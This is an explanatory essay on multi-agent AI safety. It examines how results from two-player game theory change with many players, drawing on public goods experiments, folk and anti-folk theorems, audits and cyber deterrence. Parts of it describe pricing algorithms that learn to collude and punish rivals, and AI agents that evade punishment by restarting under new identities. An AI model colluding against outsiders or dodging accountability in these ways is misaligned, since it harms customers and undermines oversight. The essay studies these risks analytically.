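# Multi-agent AI safety with many players: which two-player results survive

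## What changes when a game has more than two players

Multi-agent AI safety is the study of harms that arise when several decision-makers act on one another and some of them are AI systems or the organisations that build them. Its starting point is that a system can behave badly even when each of its parts behaves well. For example, two AI agents can serve their owners faithfully and still end up in a damaging fight because the owners want different things. Researchers analyse such cases using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player is any decision-maker in a game, which here means an AI agent, a state, or a developer (a company or state project that trains frontier AI systems). Much of the theory the field relies on was developed for games with exactly two players.

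*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. In one of the paper's experiments, two language models had to make way for emergency vehicles. One had been trained on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Conflict is any outcome, among players whose goals partly differ, that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. It includes overfished lakes as well as wars. Collusion is cooperation where outsiders need competition, as when rival sellers' pricing programs learn to keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues expect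 miscoordination to ease as models communicate better. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because they arise from the agents' own goals. The paper also lists seven conditions that contribute to these failures: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable dynamics, weak commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in groups, and security vulnerabilities specific to groups.

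Two-player models are common in this field. Researchers test learning algorithms and language models on repeated two-player games, and theorists model AI development as a race between two rivals. Some safety schemes set one AI system against another and depend on the two not cooperating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* describes a shift from one model serving one user to many systems, agents and humans interacting at once. Whether a two-player result still holds after that shift depends on where it relies on there being exactly two players.

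### The two-player game

Suppose two developers each have one unit of engineering effort. Each can keep the unit for its own product, where it is worth 1, or put it into a safety tool that both will use. Each unit put into the tool produces benefits worth 1.5, split equally between the developers. If both contribute, each gets a payoff (the value of the outcome to that player) of 1.5. If neither contributes, each gets 1. If only one contributes, it gets 0.75, while the other gets 1.75, which is 1 from its own product plus 0.75 from the tool.

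Those payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by how a player ranks four outcomes. From best to worst, they are defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. Here, cooperating means contributing the unit and defecting means keeping it. A developer gets 0.25 more by keeping its unit than by contributing it, whatever the other developer does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Both developers get 1 when both could have had 1.5, which is what Hammond and colleagues call conflict.

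Repetition can change this. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied military strategy for the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash commented on a draft of their report and described a strategy now known as "grim": cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. In a repeated game, the same game played over many rounds, a player can answer past behaviour, so defection today has a price tomorrow. How heavily that price weighs depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. (One can also read δ as the chance that there will be a next round.)

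A developer that defects against a partner playing grim gains 0.25 once and loses 0.5 in every later round. The later losses add up to 0.5 × δ/(1 − δ), which outweighs the gain once δ exceeds one third. Two moderately patient players can therefore sustain cooperation without outside enforcement, so long as neither knows which round will be the last. If both know, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the last round. The threat of punishment then can't deter defection in the round before it, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round. Folk theorems extend the positive result to a very wide range of games.

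### What it means to add players

If more developers share the tool and nothing else changes, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a public goods game, in which each player can contribute to a benefit that all share. Each player is tempted to free-ride, taking the benefit while leaving others to contribute. Each contributed unit still creates 1.5 units of benefit, but more players now divide it. The giver gets back 0.75 in a group of two, 0.15 in a group of ten and 0.015 in a group of a hundred, for a net loss of 0.25, 0.85 and 0.985 respectively. If everyone contributes, each player still gets 1.5 instead of 1, whatever the group size.

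The larger temptation means that players must be more patient to sustain cooperation, but the patience required levels off as the group grows. If all players follow the grim strategy, and stop contributing for good once anyone defects, cooperation needs a δ of at least 0.33 with two players, 0.63 with ten and 0.66 with a hundred. The minimum never exceeds two thirds, so by this calculation a large number of players alone does not make cooperation impossible.

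All of that holds the total benefit of a contribution fixed, but for many goods the total grows with the number of players. A safety technique that one developer publishes, for example, loses no value when a tenth developer reads it. A model of such a good keeps the individual return at 0.75, so the total benefit rises with each added player. Each contributor then loses 0.25 at every group size, while universal cooperation becomes more valuable as the group grows.

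| Players | Total benefit fixed at 1.5: return to the giver | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Return to the giver fixed at 0.75: payoff to each if all contribute | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 7.5 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.66 | 75 | 0.003 |

In one pair of experiments, larger groups cooperated more in one game and less in the other. Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, recruited Americans through an online labour market to play a single round. In a public goods game with the individual return fixed at 0.5, members of groups of forty contributed more than members of groups of four. In the other game, a cooperator paid 10 cents to create 30 cents for the remaining players to share, however many there were, and groups of eleven cooperated less than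 pairs. The evidence for the fall is weaker (a p-value of 0.04, against 0.0002 for the rise), and each game had only about 130 to 150 subjects.

Older work supports this. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, found that larger groups did worse when the individual return shrank with size, but found no effect of group size alone. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 multi-round experiments with 1,908 students. At an individual return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more on average than groups of 4 and 10, but at 0.75 size made no visible difference. The stakes may explain some of this. At a return of 0.30, full cooperation earned each member of a group of four an extra 10 cents a round in the experiment's currency, and each member of a group of a hundred an extra $14.50. Nosenzo,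 Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, also found that groups of eight cooperated more than groups of four when the individual return was low.

If players are self-interested, the equilibrium contribution in these experiments is zero at every group size, but on average these subjects gave more. In two groups of a hundred that Isaac and colleagues describe in detail, more than a third of the students contributed nothing in the tenth round. These results come from people playing for small sums or course credit, and AI agents may not share the habits that produced them.

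The individual return also need not stay fixed or shrink in proportion as the group grows. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2022), in *Group-size dependent synergy in heterogeneous populations*, modelled populations in which larger groups multiply contributions by more, and found that the usual advantage of small groups reversed. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (2015) lets the return vary with both group size and the number of cooperators, and cites evidence that middle-sized groups sometimes cooperate most. Brennan and Brooks, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, dispute the textbook claim that the temptation to defect grows with the number of players. They argue that in realistic cases it depends instead on how many others already cooperate, because each extra bit of a public good is worth less when there is already plenty of it.

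Some many-player dilemmas have a different payoff structure from a public goods game. In a vote, or any project that needs a minimum number of helpers, one more contribution matters only if it brings the total up to that minimum. If 25 supporters need 13 votes to win, it is an equilibrium for exactly 13 to vote, and also for nobody to vote. In a shared pasture, most of the benefit of restraint goes to the herders who show none, and the temptation to graze grows as others hold back. Described informally, all of these games resemble the prisoner's dilemma. A claim that cooperation gets harder as more AI developers enter the field is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which game the developers are playing and what stays constant as their number grows.

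### What two-player models take for granted

The reassuring ceiling on δ assumes that every player learns of a defection at once and responds. That assumption is harmless with two players, but with more it leaves out most of the difficulty.

In a two-player game, it is easy to identify a defector. A developer that contributed its own unit and sees a tool half as good as it should be knows that the other developer held back. With three players, the same shortfall leaves two suspects, and with a hundred it leaves ninety-nine. The students in the experiments of Isaac and colleagues had this problem because they saw only the group's total and their own earnings after each round, not who had given what. Players in this position lack two separate things: monitoring, meaning what they can observe about each other's past actions and how accurately, and attribution, meaning tracing a harmful act to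 the player that carried it out. AI agents make both harder. Hammond and colleagues note that when many agents learn at once, it can be unclear whose action caused a good or bad result. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between AI agents in markets, cites a taxonomy by Idowu and colleagues that lists attribution among the open problems, together with "identity fluidity". If an agent can change its name or restart as a copy, other players have no record of its past actions on which to base punishment.

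In a pair, punishment also harms only the defector. When its partner stops contributing, the defector loses 0.75 a round, three times what it gained by defecting. In the group of ten with the total benefit fixed, one player who stops contributing takes just 0.15 a round from the defector, which gained 0.85, and takes the same amount from each of the eight innocent players. Six of the nine others must withdraw together before the defector loses more than it gained. In the group of a hundred, 66 of the 99 others must do so. Someone has to organise this, and the innocent players may mistake the first withdrawals for new defections. A punishment aimed at one player, such as a fine or exclusion from the tool, avoids these side effects but again requires knowing who defected.

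With more than two players, some can form a coalition, a subset that coordinates its actions, possibly against the rest. Two players can only act alone or all together. Three players can form three pairs, ten can form 1,012 groups larger than one and smaller than all, and for a hundred the number of such groups has 31 digits. Hammond and colleagues point out that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. That guarantee fails with three players. Suppose each of three players names another, and any two who name each other take one unit from the third. It is an equilibrium for all three to name someone at random, and each then breaks even on average. But if two of them privately agree to name each other, the third loses a unit every time. A two-player model cannot represent collusion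 in the ordinary sense, a secret arrangement between some parties at the expense of others, unless someone adds a third party to be the victim.

Last, two players share a single channel, so each hears everything the other says. Ten players have 45 possible two-way links and a hundred have 4,950, so a player can tell one neighbour that it will contribute and another that it will not. The extra links also matter for agents with identical goals. These agents can coordinate perfectly by following a plan that one of them announces, but only if the announcement reaches everyone and everyone knows that it did.

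### A few named players, or a crowd

How many of these assumptions fail depends on how many players there are and whether they can be identified. Developers and states are few and identifiable. For example, a military simulation by Rivera and colleagues, described by Hammond and colleagues, had eight nations, each controlled by an AI agent. Eight players can meet, sign an agreement and keep records of each other's conduct. They may still fail to trace a covert act, but the assumption that fails most reliably is that players can't form coalitions, because three of the eight can always make a side deal.

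AI agents can also be many in the sense of forming a large, anonymous population. Software is easy to copy, and a developer can spread the cost of training one system over what Hammond and colleagues put at "millions of instances". *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that researchers have already simulated societies of up to hundreds of thousands of language-model agents. Those agents were not deployed in the world, but Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, expect the number of assistants acting for users to grow. In populations this large, most players never meet the same partner twice, or cannot tell if they have, so they cannot track reputations or punish the particular players who wronged them.

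Copies also make it hard to say how many players there are. A thousand copies that work for one company towards one goal can miscoordinate, but they have nothing to bargain over, so for many purposes they amount to one player. If they serve a thousand different customers, they are a thousand players that think alike. Some decision theorists hold that this likeness changes what it is rational to do, because an agent facing near-duplicates of itself can reason that they will probably choose as it does. In the public goods game with a hundred players, such an agent would contribute, because it would compare the payoff of 1.5 if all contribute with the payoff of 1 if none do, instead of comparing the unit it gives up with the 0.015 that unit returns to it. Other theorists reject the argument because one agent's choice does not cause the others'. If the argument holds, a hundred copies could cooperate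 in a single round where two strangers could not.

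## Cooperation through reciprocity and punishment in large groups

A player using the grim strategy defects forever once its partner has defected. A milder strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. In an early computer tournament, game theorists submitted fourteen programs to play the game against one another, and tit-for-tat won, although it was the simplest.

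Suppose the two developers who share a safety tool both play tit-for-tat, and one of them keeps its unit for a single round. It gains 0.25 in that round. In the next round it contributes again while its partner retaliates, so it gets 0.75 instead of 1.5. The discounted loss at least offsets the gain if δ is at least one third, which is the same threshold as for grim.

### Tit-for-tat in a group

In a group of ten, a player has nine previous moves to copy, and they may differ. It can contribute whenever enough of the others contributed in the last round, but no threshold works as well as tit-for-tat does in a pair. If the threshold is eight, one developer can keep its unit in every round and nobody responds. If the threshold is nine, a single defection makes the whole group stop contributing, including players who did nothing wrong.

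In 1988, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled the evolution of reciprocity in larger groups, where strategies that earn more become more common. According to Henrich and Boyd's (2001) summary of the result, natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups larger than about ten unless the members are very closely related.

A calculation with the shared tool shows why. Suppose developers meet in randomly formed groups, δ is 0.9, and each developer either never contributes or contributes until it sees anyone defect. A conditional contributor loses by contributing in the first round, whoever its partners are, and gains later only if all of them are conditional contributors too. In pairs, conditional contributors do better than developers who never contribute once they make up 6% of the population. The threshold is 83% in groups of ten and 98% in groups of a hundred. Raising δ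 to 0.99 lowers the last two figures only to 64% and 96%. Conditional cooperation can therefore persist once nearly everyone practises it, but the first few to try it do worse than those who never contribute. Relatedness helps because relatives tend to share a strategy, so conditional contributors meet each other more often than they would by chance. Copies of one AI agent would have the same advantage if they were grouped together.

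Boyd and Richerson's result depends partly on the all-or-nothing response. In the talk *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, Takezawa called their argument premature. Players in his model adjust their contributions according to the average contribution of the others, and he reported that this one change significantly altered the results. Takezawa and Price published the work on this continuous form of reciprocity in *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* (2010).

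Graded responses make a group more forgiving. If two tit-for-tat players start with one accidental defection, they retaliate in turn forever. Ten players who each contribute the average of what the other nine gave last time settle at nine tenths of full contribution after one lapse. But graded responses also deter defection less, because the others barely respond to one player's lapse. By this calculation, the shared tool (with its total benefit fixed) needs a δ of 0.94 in a group of ten and 0.995 in a group of a hundred. Powers and Lehmann (2016) argue more generally in *When is bigger better?* that partners' response to one player's past behaviour weakens quickly as groups grow, so reciprocity alone cannot sustain cooperation in very large groups.

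Experiments with people give similar results. According to *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem*, tit-for-tat often achieves high cooperation in two-person experiments, but not in many experiments with larger groups.

### The folk theorem and its extra condition

Tit-for-tat and grim are only two of the strategies available in a repeated game, and a group might do better with another. The folk theorem describes what the best strategies can achieve. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the shared-tool game this is 1, because a developer can always keep its unit. If the players are patient enough, any combination of average payoffs that they could produce together, and that gives each of them more than its minmax payoff, can be reached in some equilibrium of the repeated game. The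 threats that support this equilibrium are credible, meaning that players would want to carry out each punishment if it were called for.

Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved this version in 1986. It needs no further condition for two players, but for three or more they added one called full dimensionality, which requires the set of achievable payoff combinations to have as many dimensions as there are players. Roughly, it must be possible to change any one player's payoff without changing the others' in a fixed proportion.

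Two players don't need the condition because they can punish each other at the same time. After a defection, each takes the action that most limits the other's payoff for a set number of rounds, and if either departs from this, the count restarts. With three players, there may be no combination of actions that does this to all of them at once. Suppose Ann defects, and Bob and Carol have to punish her even though this lowers their own payoffs. In Fudenberg and Maskin's construction, they go through with it because they get better payoffs afterwards, which either of them forfeits by shirking. This works only if the group can reward Bob and Carol without also rewarding Ann.

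In some games it can't. Suppose three players each choose A or B, and all three get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different letters, so without the extra condition the folk theorem would allow average payoffs close to 0. But in any round at least two of the three players must each give even odds or better to the same letter. The remaining player can choose that letter and match them at least a quarter of the time. If w is the lowest average payoff in any credible equilibrium, this player can secure at least (1 − δ)/4 + δw by doing so. An equilibrium requires that w be no smaller than this, so w is at least 1/4. The players can't threaten one of their number with anything worse, because any punishment would hit all three equally. (Here the failure is harmless, since it rules out bad outcomes.)

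The shared-tool game meets the condition at every group size, which allows a better punishment than grim. Suppose a developer in the group of ten defects and gains 0.85. In the next round, it must contribute alone while the other nine keep their units, so it receives 0.15 instead of 1.5. If it complies, everyone contributes again from then on. If it refuses, the others repeat the demand. This deters defection if δ is at least 0.63, the same threshold as for grim, but each innocent player gives up 0.35 for one round instead of 0.5 in every later round. A group of ten can therefore avoid punishing everyone, provided it knows which developer defected.

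Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin extended the folk theorem in 1994 to games in which players see only noisy public signals of what others did. Their result fixes the number of players and lets the discount factor δ approach 1. A δ of 0.99 may be close enough to 1 for ten players but not for ten thousand, and theorems of this kind do not distinguish the two cases.

### How much information a large group needs

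*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) lets group size, patience and information vary together. It starts with a game in which each of N players receives the fraction of the group that cooperates, minus a fixed cost if it cooperates itself. After every round, everyone sees one bit of public information, which shows whether all the players cooperated. A single defection changes that bit in a group of any size, so everyone can respond by no longer cooperating, and the patience needed doesn't grow without limit as the group gets larger. The shared-tool example with a fixed total benefit is a version of this game with a cost of two thirds, which is why its minimum δ stayed below two thirds.

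This result fails when players make random errors. Suppose each player that intends to cooperate fails 1% of the time, independently. In a group of ten, the other nine all succeed in 91% of rounds, so a deliberate defection usually changes the bit. In a group of a thousand, the other 999 all succeed in only about one round in 23,000, so the bit almost always indicates a failure, whatever any one player does.

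A better signal could show whether failures were unusually common, but one player's action would rarely change the result either. With an error rate of 10%, it would do so at most about 4% of the time in a group of a thousand and 0.13% of the time in a group of a million.

To cover every possible signal, Sugaya and Wolitzky measure its information by its channel capacity, C. This is the largest amount that the signal can reduce uncertainty about what each of the players did. A signal with two possible values has a capacity of at most one bit, and one with four possible values at most two. Their main result is that cooperation fails when

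(1 − δ)N / C

is large. Players then behave approximately as they would if there were no future rounds. A group can offset a larger N with more patience or with more information, and at a fixed δ the number of bits it needs grows in proportion to N.

The proof combines two facts. First, when the players' errors are independent, the amounts a signal reveals about each player add up to at most C, so it reveals at most C/N per player on average. Second, future rewards and punishments can influence a player only to the extent that the signal reflects its actions. A patient group can judge a player over many rounds, but chance variation also accumulates over those rounds and hides much of the evidence.

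With δ at 0.99 and a one-bit signal, the ratio is 0.1 for ten players and 10 for a thousand. (Sugaya and Wolitzky use natural logarithms, so one bit counts as 0.69 and the ratios become 0.14 and 14.) The theorem describes what happens as the ratio grows without limit and sets no numerical threshold, so these ratios don't prove that a thousand players will fail to cooperate or that ten will succeed.

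There is also an explicit bound for any given group, but it is loose. It limits how much the average player could be forgoing, in equilibrium, by not defecting. If π is the smallest probability of any individual outcome and ū is the difference between a player's best and worst payoffs, the limit is

√(δ/(1 − δ) × C/N) × √2(1 − 2π)/π × ū.

For a thousand players with δ at 0.99, one bit and a 10% error rate, the bound is about three times ū, which rules out nothing. In the shared-tool game with the same values, it first excludes full contribution at roughly 55,000 players. Smaller groups may still fail to sustain full contribution, but the bound can't show it.

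The effect of group size depends on how information grows with the group. If players see only an aggregate outcome, such as a market price or the remaining stock of fish, C stays roughly constant, and the patience they need, measured as 1/(1 − δ), must grow at least in proportion to N. If each player generates its own signal, as sellers do in the rating systems of eBay and Airbnb, C grows with N, and larger groups no longer need more patience for this reason. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the Quebec maple syrup federation, which organises more than 7,000 producers, as an example of a large group that monitors individuals. The federation tracks its members' sales and can search rule-breakers' premises, impound their syrup and fine them.

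A large group can also sustain cooperation with little information if only a few members are tempted to defect. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider one seller who chooses between high and low quality and any number of buyers who choose whether to buy. Buyers want to buy if quality is high, so only the seller needs to be monitored. One bit of information about quality is enough for this, and with a 10% error rate the required discount factor δ is 0.59 whether there is one buyer or a million. A company that sells one AI service to many customers resembles this seller more than it resembles a contributor to a public good.

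The bound assumes that players' errors are independent, but copies of one AI model may misread the same instruction at the same moment. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that if errors are independent only between blocks of K players, KC replaces C in the bound. If all N players form one block, N cancels out and the bound no longer tightens as the group grows. Errors shared across the whole population therefore remove this barrier to cooperation, but they do not by themselves make cooperation possible.

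### Random audits

A group can get the information it needs without monitoring every player all the time. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's auditing scheme, the group publicly reveals each player's action with the same probability in every round. A folk theorem then holds if (1 − δ)N log N / C approaches zero. This is nearly the converse of their impossibility result. The two conditions differ only by a factor of log N, which is just six times larger for a million players than for ten.

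C is roughly the audit probability times N, so the probability needs to rise only with log N, although the total number of audits rises faster than the population. Suppose the shared-tool game has no errors, and the group can permanently exclude a developer from the tool once an audit catches it keeping its unit. In a group of 100, a defector gains 0.985 now and risks losing 0.5 in every later round. At a δ of 0.99, auditing each developer in 2% of rounds is enough to deter defection, which means two audits a round. The rate is about the same for a million developers, which means about 20,000 audits a round.

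Errors make permanent exclusion a bad idea. If honest developers fail by accident 10% of the time, the same audits would expel one in 500 of them every round. Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof instead divides the game into blocks of rounds, each long enough for good and bad luck to mostly cancel out. Audit results raise or lower a running score for each player, and the score determines how well the group treats that player in the next block.

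The factor log N arises because a player's luck occasionally fails to cancel out, leaving a score so extreme that the group cannot reward or punish that player any further. That player then has no reason to cooperate, and everyone must change behaviour until the block ends. A larger group is more likely to include such a player, so it needs longer blocks or more frequent audits.

Each player's score depends only on audits of that player, so nobody gains by affecting anyone else's score. The proof relies on this separation, and Sugaya and Wolitzky don't know whether the result holds without it. They also assume that the gain from one defection stays bounded as the group grows. That assumption fails in a market that expands with the number of sellers, if one seller can win all the customers by undercutting the rest.

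### Fines and price wars

Punishment can fall on one player, like a fine after an audit, or on the whole group, like a price war that hurts every seller in the market. David Hume gave an example of collective punishment in the eighteenth century. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows that the whole project ends if he fails to do his part. He thought a thousand people could not manage it.

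Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a version of Hume's claim for what they call co-linear equilibria, in which the players' future payoffs always move together along a line. (An earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, calls them "team equilibria".) If everyone gains and loses together and errors are independent, cooperation requires 1/(1 − δ) to grow almost exponentially with N. More accurate monitoring doesn't help, even if it shows exactly who failed, because the punishment falls on everyone regardless.

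A group punishment has to depend on how many players failed. Suppose the group punishes everyone whenever the number of failures exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is close to the average number of failures, chance alone often triggers punishment, and the group destroys much of the value it was trying to protect. If the threshold is high, accidental punishments are rare, but one extra defection is also very unlikely to trigger punishment, so the punishment must be very large to deter anyone. The largest punishment available is the loss of all future cooperation, whose value is proportional to 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor.

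Sugaya and Wolitzky explain this with a bell-curve approximation, which gives rough figures for the shared-tool game with a 10% error rate. 1/(1 − δ) must be at least about 4 for a hundred players, 5,000 for a thousand, and 2 × 10³² for ten thousand. For comparison, it is 100 when δ is 0.99. Exact figures would differ but grow in the same way. A small group can therefore rely on shared punishment, while a group of thousands has to single out the players who defected.

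Targeted punishment works better even when information is too scarce to monitor everyone closely. Learning about a few randomly chosen players and responding to them individually is better than learning the total and responding to everybody. Sugaya and Wolitzky call this a new prediction and suggest testing it. The nearest experiment they cite, by Camera, Casari and Bigoni in 2013, included a treatment with public monitoring and found that larger groups cooperated less, but it did not compare the two kinds of punishment.

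People often punish individuals when they can. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) cites laboratory and field evidence that people punish non-cooperators, even ones they will not meet again. Mathematical results about targeted punishment usually assume that someone will carry it out, even at a loss to themselves.

### Anti-folk theorems

Anti-folk theorems are results in which repetition fails to support cooperation. Mallesh Pai, Aaron Roth and Jonathan Ullman proved one in 2014 using differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that changing one person's data barely changes what an observer sees. In a repeated game, this means that a defector barely changes what the other players see. Pai, Roth and Ullman showed that with a fixed discount factor δ and sufficiently private signals, players in equilibrium act approximately as they would in a single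 round. They also argued that many signals become private in this sense as the number of players grows.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2026 theorem is stronger. Arguments like those in the 2014 paper give a condition with (1 − δ)² in place of 1 − δ. With δ at 0.99 and one bit, the newer ratio reaches 10 at 1,000 players, while the older one doesn't reach 10 until 100,000.

Both theorems are about too little information. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) identifies a separate obstacle. In its model, players are anonymous and some of them, the "bad apples", defect in every round. The others don't know how many bad apples there are. A rational player that always defects makes a population with five bad apples look like one with six. If the group reacts strongly to one more defector, the existing bad apples will destroy cooperation, but if it reacts weakly, a rational player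 does better by imitating a bad apple. When the distribution of the number of bad apples is smooth enough that five and six are about equally likely, cooperation disappears from the prisoner's dilemma in large anonymous populations. More patience doesn't restore it, because a player can imitate a bad apple forever.

Persistent names would remove this problem, since players could avoid the bad apples and cooperate with everyone else. The problem would return if AI agents could restart under new names. Persistent names are also not enough if players don't share what they know. In a related model from 2021, Sugaya and Wolitzky study players who meet in random pairs and see only their own encounters. After one round, the population has enough information to identify every bad apple, but that information is scattered among the players, so cooperation depends on how quickly it spreads.

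### Pricing algorithms with two, three and four sellers

Competing sellers that keep prices high face the same problem as the developers who share a tool, although here cooperation harms customers. In the simplest model, N identical sellers charge the monopoly price and split the profit equally. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one round, but the price war that follows leaves every seller with no profit. Each seller prefers to keep the price high only if δ is at least 1 − 1/N, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.75 for four and 0.99 for a hundred. Unlike in the shared-tool game, the required δ approaches 1 as the number of sellers grows, because the gain from undercutting increases relative to each seller's share.

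In simulations published in 2020, economists studied pricing programs that learned by trial and error, with no instruction to collude and no way to communicate except through prices. They measured the programs' profit gain on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level. The gain was 85% with two programs competing, 64% with three and 56% with four.

Part of the decline occurred because learning became harder. Each program kept a table of what it had learned about every combination of recent prices, and the table grew from 3,375 entries with two sellers to more than 750,000 with four. When the economists let three programs explore for longer, the gain rose to about 75%. The fall from 85% to 64% therefore overstates how much a third seller weakens the incentive to collude.

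The programs had also learned to punish. When the economists forced one of two sellers to cut its price for a single round, the other responded by cutting its own, and both prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The punishment made the price cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. With three or more sellers, the price wars tended to last longer and push prices lower. These punishments were collective, but conditions were favourable, with at most four sellers and every program able to observe every price without error.

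Human sellers seem to find collusion harder than the programs do. In a 2013 summary of early laboratory experiments, Potters and Suetens wrote that two sellers often colluded without communicating, three rarely did, and four or more almost never did. In some later experiments, three or four people coordinated about as well as the programs.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compared people and self-learning programs in the same market. With two firms, prices stayed the same or rose as more firms used a program. With three, programs weakened competition only if most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced, so a third firm did not reliably protect customers.

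These programs learned about markets only from the prices and profits they had seen. A language model that sets prices has already been trained on a great deal of text about competition and price wars, so it may not need long trial and error to learn how to punish. The number of sellers could therefore affect it differently, especially where collusion declined because learning was difficult.

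## Deterrence with several possible attackers

A seller that answers a rival's price cut with a price war is practising deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening to punish it. States use the same kind of threat against invasions and cyberattacks, and some writers want them to use it against dangerous AI projects. Suppose a state would gain g from an attack, its victim would retaliate with probability p, and retaliation would cost the attacker c. The attack doesn't pay if

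p × c > g.

If the attack is worth 1 and retaliation costs 5, p must be above 20%.

Traditional work on deterrence focused mainly on whether the victim would retaliate, since retaliating can't undo the damage. Other questions are easy to answer when there is one possible attacker and one victim, because the victim knows who attacked and can't leave retaliation to somebody else, and no third party profits from the fight. With more players, none of this is certain.

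### How one attacker gives cover to others

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers. At most one has an opportunity to attack at a time, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees a signal, which represents all its evidence, such as the location of a server or the style of some malicious code. The signal may be a false alarm, miss a real attack or point to the wrong attacker.

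The defender benefits from retaliating but pays an extra cost if its target is innocent. If the benefit is a quarter of that cost, it retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure. Because of false alarms, a state can suffer retaliation even if it has done nothing, and that part of the risk does not discourage it from attacking. If p₀ is the chance of retaliation when it does not attack, the condition for deterrence becomes

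(p − p₀) × c > g.

Suppose two states, A and B, attack equally often, the evidence points to the right one 80% of the time, and there are no false alarms. The defender retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. When the evidence points to A, the defender is 80% sure and retaliates. If B starts to attack three times as often, more of the evidence against A comes from B's attacks, so the defender is only 57% sure of A's guilt and holds back. A can then attack without retaliation as long as it attacks no more than three quarters as often as B.

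B's aggression therefore encourages A's, although neither gains directly from the other's attacks. The escalation is limited because suspicion of each state depends on how often it attacks relative to the others. If every attacker doubled its rate, each would look at least as guilty as before and face at least as much retaliation. Baliga and colleagues use this fact to prove that their model has only one equilibrium.

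Having more suspects does not by itself make deterrence harder. With ten equally active states, evidence that is right 80% of the time still leaves the defender 80% sure who attacked. If the mistakes fall evenly on the other nine, one aggressive state also does less to shield the others from retaliation. With two states, A escapes retaliation once B attacks a third more often than A. With ten, one state must attack more than four times as often as each of the others before the others escape. The difficulty is keeping the evidence that accurate, since a random guess is right half the time with two suspects and a tenth of the time with ten.

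Some states may also be wrongly blamed more often than others, because an attacker can imitate another state. According to American officials cited by Baliga and colleagues, Russia's military intelligence agency used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a prime suspect after its hack of Sony Pictures. In an extension of the model, attackers gain most by imitating states that attack often and whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify, because a defender readily believes evidence against them.

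A defender therefore can't deter each adversary separately. If it assumed that every attack came from the most aggressive state, the others could attack freely. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* that an American policy focused only on China and Russia would tempt other adversaries to attack. Their model implies that those attacks would in turn make China and Russia less suspect.

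### When better attribution backfires

In this model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. Detecting more attacks also strengthens it if the defender can correctly identify who carried out the newly detected ones. Better detection also helps if the defender remains just as good at telling attackers apart.

A defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting it without enough confidence to punish the attacker. Such a detection deters nobody, and it makes attacks by others harder to attribute. In 1998, for example, the US Defense Department initially attributed intrusions into military computers to Iraq, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. If mistakes like this make the United States unwilling to respond to real Iraqi attacks, it would do better not to detect the teenagers.

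Better detection backfires when the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which Israel and Saudi Arabia may attack Iran, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of each country's attacks and correctly identifies the rest, except for another third of Saudi attacks, which it mistakes for Israeli ones. In equilibrium Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack, Saudi Arabia takes 50%, and Iran retaliates whenever it detects an attack.

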